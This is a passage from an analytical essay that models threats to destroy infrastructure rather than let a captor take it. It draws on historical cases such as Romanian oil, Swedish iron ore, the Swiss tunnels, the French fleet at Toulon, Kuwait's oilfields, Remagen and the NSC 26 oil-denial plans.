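| 1915 | 1.6 | – |
| 1916 | 0.9 | – |
| 1917 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 1918 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The higher figure for 1918, 0.82 million tonnes, is more plausible. Europe Centenary's *The extent of the plunder perpetrated by the German military administration* cites German railway statistics in which 1,140,809 tonnes of oil and oil products left Romania during the occupation, 889,944 of them for Germany. If Romania had produced only 0.1 million tonnes in 1918, its output for 1917 and 1918 would have been about 0.8 million, and the other 0.3 million tonnes shipped would have had to come from stocks that survived the fires. With the higher figure, the two-year total is about 1.5 million, which covers the shipments and leaves some for the troops in Romania. Sources agree less on how far output fell in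 1917. *The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916* puts it at a third of the 1916 level, while Gliech's table puts it at more than three quarters.

At the 1914 rate, Romania would have produced 3.6 million tonnes in two years. The occupiers got about 1.5 million, or 41 per cent, so if V is 100, W was about 41. The burned stocks were a further loss to Germany. With the earlier values for the other terms (p = 0.512, c = 10), a holder could have asked for terms worth about 40, compared with 51 when W was 20. The 1914 rate may be too high a baseline, since output had already fallen to 1.6 million tonnes in 1915. With the 1915 rate as the baseline, W rises to about 46.

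The 1916 demolition of Romania's oil industry deprived Germany of more than half of two years' output. But production was rising, from 37 per cent of the 1914 level in the first full year of occupation to 45 per cent in the second. If Germany had kept Romania for ten years, it might have lost a much smaller share of the total output.

### Repair time and the captor's patience

Germany held Maikop for less than six months and the Romanian oil region for almost two years, which explains much of the difference in how much oil it got from each. If a wrecked field produces nothing for r months and then returns to full output, a captor who holds it for h months loses a share r/h of what an intact field would have produced in that time, or all of it if r is larger than h. Real fields recover gradually, as Romania's did, but this simple model shows how strongly the loss depends on h.

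For a repair time of six months, as in Schlicht's estimate for Maikop, and the same p and c as before, the model gives these ceilings:

| Months held (h) | W, if V = 100 | Most the holder can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | about 61 |
| 24 | 75 | about 23 |
| 120 | 95 | about 13 |

The damage is the same in every row. A captor who expects to leave after half a year would concede a lot to avoid it, while one who expects to stay for ten years would concede little more than they would lose by fighting.

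The effect of a threat depends on how long the captor expects to stay when he makes his decision. In July 1942 Hitler believed that he had shattered Soviet resistance, so he had no reason to think that he would lose Maikop by January. The time needed for repairs ended up denying him nearly all the oil he could have taken from the field, but beforehand it could have looked like a tolerable delay. But Germany was already short of fuel, so even if it had kept the field for good, a six-month delay would have hurt it more than a captor with ample fuel.

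The holder can make repairs take longer by removing people as well as equipment. The Soviet evacuation took skilled workers east with their machines. At Maikop the Germans struggled to find enough labour, although by November the repair unit had 4,574 soldiers, 1,632 civilians and 1,018 prisoners of war. Its commander said in October that he could bring one field into operation if he got 900 more prisoners at once and another 2,500 before winter. In Romania some of the experts had stayed, and GEO ExPro reports that geologists from the oil company Steaua Română helped to restore production under the occupation. Keeping the old engineers clearly helps a captor, but two cases can't show how much of the difference was due to staff.

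Repairs also take longer if the parts of a system depend on one another. A working well at Maikop was of limited use without a pipeline, a refinery and electricity for the pumps, and the Germans had to restore all of them. The repair unit hoped to have a temporary refinery with about a tenth of the old one's capacity at Krasnodar by January 1943, but by then the Red Army was approaching the city.

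When the captor leaves early, the holder gets back an asset that still needs repair. The Red Army retook Maikop on 29 January 1943, and in July 1944 the region was producing 1,200 tonnes of oil a day, about 20 per cent of its pre-war rate, according to Military Review. Damage during the German retreat may explain some of that shortfall. The Dnieper power station did not generate electricity again until 1947, though retreating German troops had also tried to blow up the dam in 1943. Romanian oil production took six years after the Germans left to regain its pre-war level, but weak demand in Europe also slowed the recovery.

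## Whether the holder would really do it

When a holder threatens destruction in advance, the captor has to estimate w, the chance that the holder will actually give the order. Nobody offered Germany terms before the demolitions in Romania and at Maikop, but during the Second World War it had reason to think that Sweden and Switzerland might wreck things it needed. France promised to sink its fleet rather than give it up. In 1990 Iraq threatened to destroy oilfields, including those it had just seized in Kuwait.

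### Sweden's iron ore

Germany bought much of its iron ore from Sweden. Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish trade negotiator, headed the commercial department of the Foreign Ministry from 1939 to 1941. According to an undergraduate thesis, *Sweden's Foreign Policy Toward Nazi Germany During World War II* (Saxonberg, 1984), he told German delegations several times that even if Sweden did not destroy the mines quickly, it could wreck their power stations in moments. The story seems to come from a lecture that Hägglöf himself gave in 1960. His warning was about what Sweden could do, so it bears on t, the chance that the staff would act in time, and s, the chance that the destruction would work, but the Germans still had to guess w, the chance that Sweden would really do it.

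McKinney and Harris, writing for the US Army War College, cite this threat as a precedent for their Taiwan plan. Nickels (2025) thinks Sweden was probably better at appeasing the warring powers than at deterring them. For instance, Sweden had a plan to destroy its specialized ball-bearing works but never said publicly what it wanted the plan to prevent.

Germany had a lot to lose. The figures below, from Fritz's *German-Swedish Economic Relations During World War II*, are for the iron content of the ore.

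| Year | From Sweden (thousand tons) | Germany's total supply (thousand tons) | Swedish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6,226 | 15,099 | 41% |
| 1940 | 5,339 | 13,378 | 40% |
| 1941 | 5,027 | 18,704 | 27% |
| 1942 | 4,205 | 18,153 | 23% |
| 1943 | 5,568 | 20,250 | 27% |
| 1944 | 2,628 | 10,980 | 24% |

The Swedish share fell once Germany controlled the French mines, but the total understates the value of what Sweden supplied. Swedish ore was so rich in iron that using it saved Germany about 2 million tons of coal a year. German arms makers also needed Sweden's low-phosphorus grades, which they could not get anywhere else.

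It is much harder to show that Hägglöf's warning kept Germany out. Gilmour (2025), in *Justifiable caution*, finds no evidence of an actual German plan to invade Sweden in 1940. In February 1940, however, German planners proposed sending a small force to secure the railway that carried the ore to the Norwegian port of Narvik. German military intelligence also planned to sabotage the mines and their power supply if British and French troops landed in Norway, but Hitler stopped the scheme for fear of giving away his own plans for Norway. The intelligence officers evidently believed the mines were easy to disable, so they had little reason to doubt Hägglöf on that point.

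When Germany studied an invasion of Sweden in 1943, the obstacle was a shortage of troops. In December the German command in Norway concluded that an attack would stall without a full armoured corps. Hägglöf had good reason to remember his warnings as important, but he attributed Sweden's escape to "the simple fact that Hitler had other plans to pursue". In April 1940 those plans included the attack on France.

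Trade could also explain why Germany left Sweden alone. Suppose the mines would be worth 100 to Germany if it owned them, and it already got 85 of that by buying the ore, so it would give up only 15 by not invading. If an invasion would cost 10 and wrecked mines would be worth 20, the condition for deterrence is 15 ≤ 10 + 80p, so p has to be only about 0.06. With t and s at 0.8, a w of 0.1 is enough, so the threat would have worked even if Germany thought there was a 90% chance that Sweden was bluffing. But if an invasion would cost 15 or more, Germany would have stayed out without any threat, and nobody can tell from the outcome which of these was true.

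Sweden could not have relied on the threat alone. If it had stopped selling ore in 1940, Germany would have had no Swedish supply to lose by invading, so even certainty that Sweden would carry out the threat might not have deterred it. Hermann Göring had warned in 1937 that Germany would secure the ore at "all costs".

The threat also did not stop smaller demands. Sweden let German soldiers travel to and from occupied Norway in 1940, and in 1941 it let about 15,000 cross its territory to Finland. No Swedish government would have wrecked the country's main export industry to stop a troop train. Gilmour thinks the German threats behind these demands were largely bluff, but Germany got its concessions without having to find out whether Hägglöf's threat was real.

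### Switzerland's Alpine tunnels

Germany sent Italy much of its coal through Switzerland, by the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels. In June 1940, as German troops were taking Paris, the retailer and politician Gottlieb Duttweiler wrote to the Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, about the tunnels. According to Tages-Anzeiger's *In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen* (2016), he wanted the army to prepare to blow up both along their entire length, and wanted word of this to get out. He estimated that the Gotthard line carried an average of 26 coal trains, each with about 50 wagons of 15 tonnes, or 19,500 tonnes of coal in total. The Brenner route through Austria could handle about a quarter as much.

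A few days earlier Karl Kobelt, who was about to join the Swiss government, had made a similar case to Guisan, arguing that a railway that would take weeks or months to restore would be a strong argument against invading. A few months is a short time for a captor who plans to stay for years, but Italy could hardly do without most of its coal for that long.

Guisan disagreed. He thought that Germany and Italy wanted Switzerland's railways intact for transit, and that preparing to destroy the tunnels might lead them to threaten an invasion. The work would also have taken about two years and cost 59 million francs, and Britain refused to supply the explosives. The army dropped the plan.

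Even so, a senior German official believed the threat. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the top civil servant in the German Foreign Ministry and a former envoy to Bern, wrote to his minister that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the Gotthard and the Simplon. Tages-Anzeiger takes this as proof that Duttweiler's idea had reached Hitler, but a letter to the foreign minister doesn't prove that, and Weizsäcker, who knew the Swiss well, may have worked it out for himself. Either way, he considered demolition likely even though the army had rejected the plan to prepare the full length of the tunnels.

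Historians disagree about what kept Germany out of Switzerland. Some credit the Swiss army, which withdrew into the Alps to make conquest difficult. *The Swiss “War”*, a 1945 newspaper article, describes the army's first aim as making any conquest "barren", and names the two railways as the main prize for an attacker. Golson (2011), in *The economics of neutrality*, argues instead that neutral countries made up for their military weakness by offering the warring powers economic concessions. Switzerland did both at once, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

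Nickels distinguishes the early war from later years. The German army does seem to have held back from invading at specific points early in the war. By 1943, however, it had alternatives to the Swiss railways, so the Swiss threat probably made little impression on Hitler. In the model, a second route lowers V − W, because the captor loses less when the holder blocks the tunnel. By 1945 a threat to destroy the Simplon tunnel would have been no use against Germany, because the German army was retreating and planned to blow it up itself. Italian partisans prevented this by burning the explosives, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Wehrmacht planned to dynamite Simplon Tunnel* (2020).

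Sweden and Switzerland are also unusual because they survived. According to VoxEU, dozens of European states were neutral when the war began, and by 1945 only six were still independent or unaligned. Looking only at the survivors may overstate how effective their actions were.

### The French fleet

France had one of the largest navies in the world when it asked Germany for an armistice in June 1940. Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the navy, promised British leaders that Germany would never get the ships. On 24 June he secretly ordered crews to prepare to sink their ships if any foreign power tried to seize them. This was a threat aimed at Germany, but Britain had more need than Germany to believe it, because captured French battleships could have helped Germany invade or starve Britain.

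In 1940, Britain did not fully trust France's promise to sink its fleet rather than let Germany take it. France had agreed in March not to make a separate peace, and it had just made one. The armistice required the fleet to disarm in port under German or Italian supervision, and German troops might one day reach the ships there before the crews could sink them. Germany promised not to use the ships in the war, but the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, considered that promise worthless.

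On 3 July a British force arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria. Its commander told the French admiral there, Marcel Gensoul, that he could join the British, sail with reduced crews to a British port or the French West Indies, or sink his ships within six hours. Gensoul replied that they would never fall intact into German or Italian hands and that he would meet force with force. That evening the British opened fire. Their attacks on the base killed almost 1,300 French sailors.

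Churchill could have had reason to attack the French fleet even if he believed Darlan. Suppose German capture of the fleet would do Britain 100 units of harm, and attacking it would do 8, through dead allies and French hatred. Let p be the probability that the French would sink their ships to prevent capture. If the attack removes the danger, it is worthwhile whenever (1 − p) × 100 is more than 8, that is, whenever p is below 0.92. On these figures, someone who thought it 90 per cent likely that the French would sink their ships would still have attacked. A threat can deter an enemy even if he thinks it will probably fail, but a third party who would suffer badly from a capture needs to be nearly certain that the destruction would happen.

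The French kept the pledge. In November 1942, after Allied troops landed in French North Africa, Germany occupied southern France, where the largest part of the remaining fleet lay at Toulon. Before dawn on 27 November, German forces entered the base to take the ships by surprise. The French commander, Admiral Jean de Laborde, ordered the fleet scuttled, and his crews sank about 77 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers, leaving the Germans little of use.

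Darlan's promise to keep the French fleet out of German hands had held for more than two years, through a change of government and the deaths at Mers-el-Kébir. But it did not stop Germany from trying to take the fleet. The Germans attacked Toulon at night without warning to try to reach the ships before the crews could destroy them, which suggests that they took the threat seriously. They could also accept failure, because Germany wanted above all to keep the ships from joining the Allies, and sinking them served that aim nearly as well as capturing them.

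### Kuwait's oilfields

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 23 September Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, threatened to attack Israel and the region's oilfields if the United Nations embargo strangled his country, and Iraqi troops prepared Kuwait's wells for demolition. Iraq did not lawfully own the wells, but its threat worked in the same way as an owner's. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991 and sent in ground forces on 24 February. By the end of that month Iraqi troops had set more than 600 wells on fire. Crews put out the last fire in November.

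This threat failed even though hardly anyone could call it a bluff. The main reason is that the coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and unable to dominate the Gulf, and it could achieve both with the wells on fire. Suppose freeing Kuwait was worth 100 to the coalition with the oilfields intact and 80 with them burning, and the war would bring losses of 20. Even with p at 1, the ceiling on T is 40, which is 20 for the oilfields plus 20 for the war. Leaving Iraq in possession would have meant giving up all 100, so the coalition attacked.

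The coalition had already gone without Kuwaiti oil for six months when Iraq burned the wells. The embargo had cut off exports from Iraq and Kuwait since August 1990, and Saudi Arabia and other producers had replaced most of them. The fires therefore deprived the coalition only of future supply, and the wells could be repaired. Germany, by contrast, would have lost ore it was using every week if Sweden had wrecked its mines.

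Iraq's threat also came with no assurance that the coalition could rely on. The coalition would accept nothing less than a complete withdrawal, and Iraq had strong reason to burn the wells as it left. On 22 February, while Soviet diplomats were still trying to arrange a withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush accused Saddam of starting a scorched-earth policy and gave him until noon the next day to begin leaving. By then Iraq was already burning wells, and waiting would only give it time to burn more.

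Meanwhile, in a letter dated 5 January, Bush had warned Saddam that he and his country would pay "a terrible price" if he destroyed the oilfields. The threat was meant to deter Saddam by making him expect harsher reprisals. But Iraq was about to lose the wells in any case, so it lost almost nothing by wrecking them, and coalition aircraft were soon bombing it already. The United Nations later made Iraq pay about $52 billion in compensation for the invasion. The largest single award, almost $15 billion, went to Kuwait's national oil company for lost production. Iraq finished paying in 2022. Saddam was trying to survive the month, so a penalty that far in the future probably mattered little to him.

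### Preparations and pledges

A holder whose threat is in doubt can try to bind itself beforehand. The most obvious step is to prepare the demolition where the enemy can see it. This raises t and s, but it is what Sawada and colleagues call burning money, so it doesn't penalize the holder for backing down. At most, a captor who sees a government spend two years and 59 million francs preparing a demolition may conclude that the government is serious.

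Switzerland eventually made this kind of preparation routine. 99% Invisible's *Self Sabotage*, drawing on a 1980s book by the American journalist John McPhee, describes bridges and tunnels that the Swiss designed from the start for demolition, with defences nearby to stop an enemy from repairing them. The defences matter as much as the design, since slower repair lowers W. A country that has built this way for decades also doesn't have to start during a crisis, when a nervous neighbour might see the work as a provocation.

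Guisan worried in 1940 that preparing to destroy the tunnels could provoke a German invasion. This risk is greatest when the potential captor already uses the infrastructure. Germany needed coal to reach Italy through the tunnels every day, and if it had seen the Swiss preparing to cut the line, it might have decided it could no longer leave them in Swiss hands. The preparations would have made both invading and staying out less attractive to Germany.

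A public pledge adds a penalty for backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who threaten in public and then retreat lose standing with their own citizens, which makes a public threat more informative than a private one. Mara's threat to wreck the water pump was 25 short of being credible, so if she announces it in the market square and would lose 30 in reputation by backing down, Tom should believe her.

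But the people listening in the square drink the water too. If they would make her suffer another 20 for leaving them without water, the threat falls short by 15 and she backs down. Fearon's argument holds only if the audience wants its leader to keep the promise. When most of the damage would fall on the audience, making the promise in public can give a leader more reason to break it. This is a smaller problem for a threat to destroy mines in the far north of Sweden than for a threat to destroy a power station that heats a city.

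A public threat can also make the other side less willing to yield. Nickels considers it a missed opportunity that Sweden made its threat privately, but Hitler might have felt obliged to answer a threat made in a speech. Saxonberg reports that Germany protested 25 times against Swedish press and radio reports in July and August 1940 alone, and that the Swedish foreign minister considered Hitler abnormally sensitive about his prestige. If a trade official made the same threat in private, the Germans could take it into account without admitting that it had worked.

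### Handing over the decision

If a holder lets someone less reluctant give the order, as Mara could with her brother, the captor has to consider what that person, rather than the holder, would lose.

The French navy is the best example. Darlan's orders of June 1940 made the crews responsible for preparing to scuttle their ships. By the time the Germans reached Toulon, Darlan was in Algiers and had gone over to the Allies, and the Vichy government could not resist anyone. The crews sank the fleet anyway. Their officers saw its capture as a disgrace, and they were about to lose it either way. Putting pressure on the politicians would not have saved the ships for Germany, because the crews could sink them without the politicians' help.

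A government that delegates the decision to destroy an asset also has to contend with the delegate's own opinions. After the Allied landings, Darlan urged de Laborde to bring the fleet across to Africa. De Laborde detested the British and refused. He was as determined to keep the fleet from the Allies as from the Germans, so the Allies lost the use of ships that could have fought for them. Delegation can also keep a government from learning of a better offer. When Gensoul reported the British ultimatum to his superiors on 3 July, he left out the option of sailing to the West Indies, which might have saved his ships and his men.

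An automatic trigger that destroys the asset as soon as an invasion begins goes further, because w no longer depends on anyone's willingness to give the order. McKinney and Harris suggest such a mechanism for Taiwan, but none of the four cases here (Sweden, Switzerland, France and Iraq) had one.

It is hard to prove that an automatic trigger can't be switched off. Mara might rig her cart to roll into the harbour when anyone else touches the brake, but she would be wise to keep a way of stopping it in case her niece leans on the brake by accident. If Tom, who wants to take the cart, suspects that she has such a switch, he must again judge whether she would let the cart be destroyed. A holder who has removed the switch can't spare the asset if the captor agrees to her terms a minute late. A captor can also use salami tactics, advancing in small steps that each stop just short of setting off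 the trigger. Triggers can also misfire, which may be the strongest argument against them.

### Danger that the holder doesn't control

With the threats that Schelling said leave something to chance, the holder can refuse to give in without also having to order the destruction.

In April 1939 a British diplomat told a Swedish negotiator that Britain would have to destroy Sweden's ore mines. Gilmour describes how British and French leaders then planned an expedition to seize the orefields, but called it off in March 1940 when Finland and the Soviet Union made peace. In May a British official was still writing that turning the ore district into a battlefield would be "greatly to our advantage". A German general considering taking the mines therefore had to worry about Britain as well as Sweden.

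Suppose Germany thought there was only a 0.2 chance that Sweden would give the order, with t and s both at 0.8. Swedish action alone then gives p = 0.128. If there is a separate 0.3 chance that fighting or a British attack would ruin the mines, the chance that they survive both risks is 0.872 × 0.7 = 0.61, so the combined p is 0.39. With the earlier values for c and V − W, the ceiling rises from about 20 to about 41. Most of the deterrence would then come from Britain, which wanted the mines wrecked for its own reasons.

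But Sweden could not promise that Britain would leave the mines alone if Germany stayed away. Britain's interest in the mines made an invasion risky for Germany, but it could also have tempted Germany to invade first, as it did in Norway. A danger like this deters an enemy only if attacking makes it much greater. If the asset is likely to be destroyed whatever the enemy does, he has no reason to hold back.

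### Destroying a little at a time

A holder with many similar assets can destroy them gradually, as in the example of Mara's cups. The holder loses less at each step than by destroying everything at once, so is more likely to take it, and the first loss is evidence that the holder may continue. In practice, gradual destruction is much like cutting off supplies, which a holder who already sells to the captor can do without destroying anything.

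Late in the war, under pressure from the Allies, Sweden reduced its ore exports to Germany from 10 million tons to 7 million for 1944. Fritz notes that Germany protested but accepted the cut, because Sweden went on delivering the low-phosphorus ore that the arms industry needed most. By autumn 1944 the trade had collapsed, and Germany was too weak to do much about it. A similar cut in 1940 might well have brought an invasion. Reducing exports in small steps let Sweden see how Germany reacted before going further, which it could not have done after wrecking a mine.

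Iraq could also have destroyed Kuwait's oilfields in stages, since it held hundreds of separate wells. But a captor who is ready to attack will see each burning well as a reason to hurry. If he needs two days to take a site and the holder destroys a tenth of it each day, he can save eight tenths by attacking at once, but gets nothing if he waits ten days. Gradual destruction therefore restrains him only if he also believes that the holder could and would destroy everything left as soon as he moved. This returns to the original question of whether she would really do it, although she has at least shown that she is prepared to destroy something.

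## What can go wrong between the order and the destruction

Mara may mean her threat and still lose her coffee cart undamaged. Tom could reach the quay before she does. Her brother, who is minding the cart, could decide that the coffee machine is too good to sink. The cart could also float after going over the edge. In the model, these dangers lower t, the chance that the staff act in time, or s, the chance that the destruction works, so p can be small even when nobody suspects the holder of bluffing.

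### Getting there first

Japan went to war in December 1941 largely for oil, and its main objective was the oil industry of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The Dutch planned to destroy it. They wrecked the oilfields on the island of Tarakan before Japanese troops captured it in January 1942, so the Japanese used a threat to try to prevent the same at their next target, Balikpapan on Borneo. On 20 January, two captured Dutch captains brought the garrison an ultimatum saying that the Japanese would execute all the Dutchmen there if it destroyed the oilfields.

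The Dutch commander ordered the demolition immediately. Japanese troops landed on the night of 23 January and found the installations wrecked. A month later they killed more than 70 captives, including eight hospital patients and three priests.

The Japanese had hoped to lower w by threatening the holder with a terrible reprisal. But the officer who had to decide was about to send his men out of the area, so the punishment would fall mainly on those who didn't get away, and the threat left w unchanged. The ultimatum also raised t, because three days' warning of the invasion gave his demolition teams time to work.

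Three weeks later, at Palembang on Sumatra, the Japanese relied on surprise. On 14 February they began dropping about 350 paratroopers around the airfield and the refineries, ahead of a larger force coming by sea. Dutch troops fought their way back into the refinery at Plaju and set stored oil on fire, but their hurried demolition did little serious damage to the refinery itself. The Dutch were as willing to wreck Plaju as Balikpapan, so they probably did less damage at Plaju because they had less time.

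Japan then used the refineries at Palembang for almost three years. In August 1944 the United States sent 54 bombers against them, and the 39 that arrived destroyed one building. British carrier aircraft cut the output of aviation fuel by three quarters in January 1945.

The oilfields that Japan captured across South-East Asia had produced about 65 million barrels in 1940. They produced roughly 26 million in 1942 and 50 million in 1943, or 58 per cent of the pre-war rate over the two years. This figure averages sites that the Dutch and British wrecked with sites that Japan took in working order, so it is closer to (1 − p)V + pW, the captor's average return before subtracting the losses of the fight, than to W, the value of a wrecked asset. Japan benefited less than the output suggests, because it could not ship all of this oil home and American submarines sank more of its tankers each year.

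A holder needs some time, d, after the first alarm to decide and then destroy the asset. The value of t is at most the chance that her warning is longer than d. Suppose d is 6 hours and the warning is equally likely to be any length up to 24 hours. She has time in 18 cases out of 24, so t is 0.75. If the captor finds a way to arrive within 8 hours of the first alarm, she has time in only 2 cases out of 8, and t falls to 0.25. With w and s at 0.8 and the usual values for the rest, the most she can ask for drops from about 48 to about 23.

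The commanders who invaded Iraq in March 2003 planned to give Iraqi troops less time to destroy oil wells than they had in 1991, when they set fire to Kuwait's wells after weeks of bombing. The Americans and British sent ground troops across the border before the main air attack, partly because of reports that wells in the southern Rumaila field were already burning. Marines secured the field within about two days, and special forces took the offshore terminals that load the oil onto tankers. Fewer than ten of several hundred wells were on fire.

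Speed may not fully explain why there were only a handful of fires. Nobody outside Baghdad knew how firmly Saddam Hussein meant to burn the fields, and a ruler who expected to survive the war had reason to keep them. The invaders had also dropped leaflets urging Iraqis to leave the wells alone. A low w, a low t or both would produce the same result. The risk of destruction did affect the attack, since the invaders gave up a longer bombardment to reach the fields sooner. A captor who hurries may accept a higher c, the loss he suffers in seizing the asset, so a threat can add slightly to his losses even when he prevents the destruction.

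### Triggers that fail and triggers that misfire

A defender facing a fast captor can shorten d by having everything ready and letting someone on the spot act without asking, but this raises the risk of accidental or premature destruction. The German army knew this risk when it was preparing to retreat across the Rhine. In October 1944, a bridge in Cologne had collapsed during an air raid because its demolition charges were already in place. Hitler then forbade his engineers to complete such preparations until the enemy was close, and required a written order from the responsible officer before anyone destroyed a bridge. Officers faced a court martial for acting too early or too late.

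On 7 March 1945 American troops reached the Ludendorff Bridge at Remagen and found it standing. A new commander, Major Hans Scheller, had arrived only that morning and kept the bridge open for German soldiers and guns still on the western bank. By some accounts, an officer asked for the demolition order in writing while the Americans were approaching. When the engineers finally tried to fire the main charge, it did not go off. One of them went out under fire and set off a reserve charge. The bridge lifted but settled back on its piers, and the Americans ran across it.

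Rules against premature demolition contributed to the German failure to destroy the bridge at Remagen. They left less time to prepare and test the charges, and made each officer afraid to act first. The engineers had also received fewer and weaker explosives than they had asked for, and nobody has established for certain why the main charge failed. The bridge collapsed ten days after its capture, killing 28 American soldiers, but by then the US army had built other crossings nearby. The capture brought the Allied advance over the Rhine forward by about three weeks.

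A court set up by Hitler condemned five officers for the loss of the bridge at Remagen, and four of them were shot. The executions made it more dangerous for other officers to wait than to blow up a bridge early, but did not help them judge when the enemy was coming.

Preparing infrastructure for demolition raises what nuclear planners call the always/never problem. A weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. A precaution against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Suppose each officer who must approve a demolition independently says yes with probability 0.9 in a real attack and 0.1 in a false alarm. Requiring two officers instead of one cuts the probability of approval in a false alarm to 0.01, but also cuts it in a real attack to 0.81.

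| Approval needed | Works in a real attack | Misfires in one false alarm | Misfires at least once in ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two officers | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| A single officer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Any two of three | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Requiring more officers to sign the order lowers both the chance of an accident and the chance of success. Requiring any two of three officers can ease this trade-off, because it does better on both than relying on one officer. The gain depends on the officers judging independently, but a single false report could fool all three, and one raid on the telephone exchange could cut them all off.

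The last column matters because a threat may have to stand for years. Suppose the holder gains 50 by keeping the asset from a captor and loses 100 by destroying it by mistake. Over ten quiet years with ten false alarms and a 0.1 chance of a real attack, she averages about −61 if she relies on a single officer and about 3 if she requires all three. If the chance of attack rises to 0.9 and she expects only one more false alarm, she averages about 41 if she requires two of the three and about 33 if she requires all three. So a holder does best with a strict rule in peacetime and a looser one when an invasion is near.

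Hitler's rule for the Rhine bridges was a switch of this kind, but changing from the strict rule to the loose one also took time. A loose rule is also a problem in a crisis because false reports are most frequent then.

The German army had made the opposite mistake a few months before Remagen, in Finnmark, the northernmost province of occupied Norway. After Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944, General Lothar Rendulic had to withdraw a German army through the Arctic with Soviet troops in pursuit. *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)* (1948), decided by the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, describes how his troops removed most of the population, then wrecked the ports, bridges and roads and all the housing. The damage was still visible three years later. Cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and the Soviet army didn't follow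 as far as Rendulic expected, so the destruction denied it almost nothing.

### When the staff would rather not

On 19 March 1945, twelve days after the Americans crossed the Rhine at Remagen, Hitler ordered the destruction of anything in Germany that the enemy could use, including factories, railways and supply depots. The order left no doubt that he was willing to destroy them, but most of the factories survived.

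Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later took much of the credit. In his account, he had warned Hitler that the war economy was about to collapse and that the German people would need what was left. He then toured the country persuading officials, generals and factory owners to ignore the order. At the end of March he got Hitler to put his ministry in charge of carrying out the order and to allow staff to disable some plants rather than destroy them, which let him delay while appearing to obey.

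Historians doubt parts of this story. Speer told it as a defendant at Nuremberg, where he escaped a death sentence, and again in his best-selling memoirs. He did obstruct the order, but in a memorandum of 18 March 1945, which came to light much later, he urged Hitler to commit every available man to a last defence of the Rhine and the Oder. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had already turned against prolonging the war. He may also have wanted to protect his friends in industry and his own career prospects after the defeat. Many managers, mayors and workers did not need his encouragement, because they lived near the plants and expected to work in them again.

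The staff's decision resembles Mara's choice about the water pump, except that the losses at stake were their own rather than the leader's. Hitler expected to be dead and believed that a defeated Germany deserved nothing, while a plant manager expected to be alive in June. Wrecking the plant would take away his job and perhaps the town's electricity without saving anyone from the Allies. The army could still shoot him for refusing, as everyone knew after Remagen, but only while it held the town.

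The army did blow up many bridges that spring. Soldiers could see how destroying a bridge would help them get away and slow the enemy, but few saw a military purpose in ruining a factory in the last weeks of the war. A single national order can therefore have a high t at one kind of site and a low t at another.

German troops had also been more willing to burn Norwegian homes. In the trial records of the Nuremberg Trials Project, a witness from Rendulic's command said that concern for the inhabitants, with winter coming, had kept it from burning Finnmark on its own initiative. But the troops burned it once they had the order. Ferdinand Jodl, one of the corps commanders, testified that the policy was plainly unnecessary, according to a Nuremberg Trials Project record of the case against Rendulic. The troops were probably more likely to obey because the people losing their homes were Norwegians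 and because the regime that could punish a refusal was five months further from its end. The two cases can't show which reason mattered more.

A holder can choose staff who share its aims, as France could with the officers of its fleet. Such people are harder to find for a power station, because those who know it best usually depend on it for their living. A captor can encourage staff to refuse the order by promising them their jobs and safety, and a captor who was good at persuasion, as some AI systems are, might do this well. The holder could respond with a harsher penalty for refusing, but Germany could not, because its penalty was already death.

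### Many hands on one decision

Speer obstructed an order that came from one man. The demolition that American and British planners designed after the war required two governments, several oil companies and the companies' employees to act together. The planners did not intend to tell the rulers of the countries where it would take place.

Under the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), the United States and Britain would prepare to remove or destroy refineries, stocks and other surface equipment in the Middle East before a Soviet army could capture them. They would carry out the plan only as a last resort. President Harry Truman approved the policy, known as NSC 26/2, in January 1949. The council's earlier paper, *NSC 26*, explained that the Soviet Union could not use the oil without these facilities, even if the wells still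 worked. It also proposed plugging the wells so that a retreating Soviet army could not set them alight and drain the reservoirs.

This plan was meant to deny infrastructure to an enemy during a retreat, and it couldn't deter anyone who hadn't heard of it. *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (Everly and Crumpley, 1996), in the Kansas City Star, first made it public.

By early 1953 the engineering was well advanced. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) quotes an American assessment that plans to deny oil facilities before a war had "never before been so perfected". The remaining difficulty was who would carry them out. Britain was responsible for Iran and Iraq, and the United States for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. After the two governments had consulted each other, the country whose nationals had the largest financial stake in the company concerned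 would give the order. British officials promised to make every effort to consult Washington about Iraq, but warned that the enemy might advance too fast for consultation.

None of the four oil companies in the American area would accept responsibility for the demolition. They feared losing their concessions, the agreements under which local rulers let them produce oil, and thought their contracts gave them no right to order employees to do such work. The State Department therefore planned to ask employees to volunteer as individuals when the moment came, though it admitted that volunteers might do less well than a trained organization. The companies could not guarantee success without military protection, and neither government was prepared to send troops to the Gulf to provide it.

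Suppose the operation needs consent from Washington, London and the company, and then enough volunteers. If each of the four independently has a 0.9 probability of arriving in time, the probability that all of them do is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Each extra consent has the same effect as another signature in the table of triggers.

The planners did not seek the consent of the rulers of the countries concerned. The progress report says they did not plan to consult local governments until a more serious emergency developed. British officials feared losing the Arab countries' help in defending the region if those countries discovered plans that assumed an enemy would overrun them. When Aramco, the American company in Saudi Arabia, asked in 1952 for permission to clear the plans with the Saudi government, Washington refused because it did not trust that government to keep the secret. Aramco then stopped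 planning for its surface installations and asked the United States to take the explosives off its property. American officials thought moving the explosives was more likely to expose the plan than leaving them in place.

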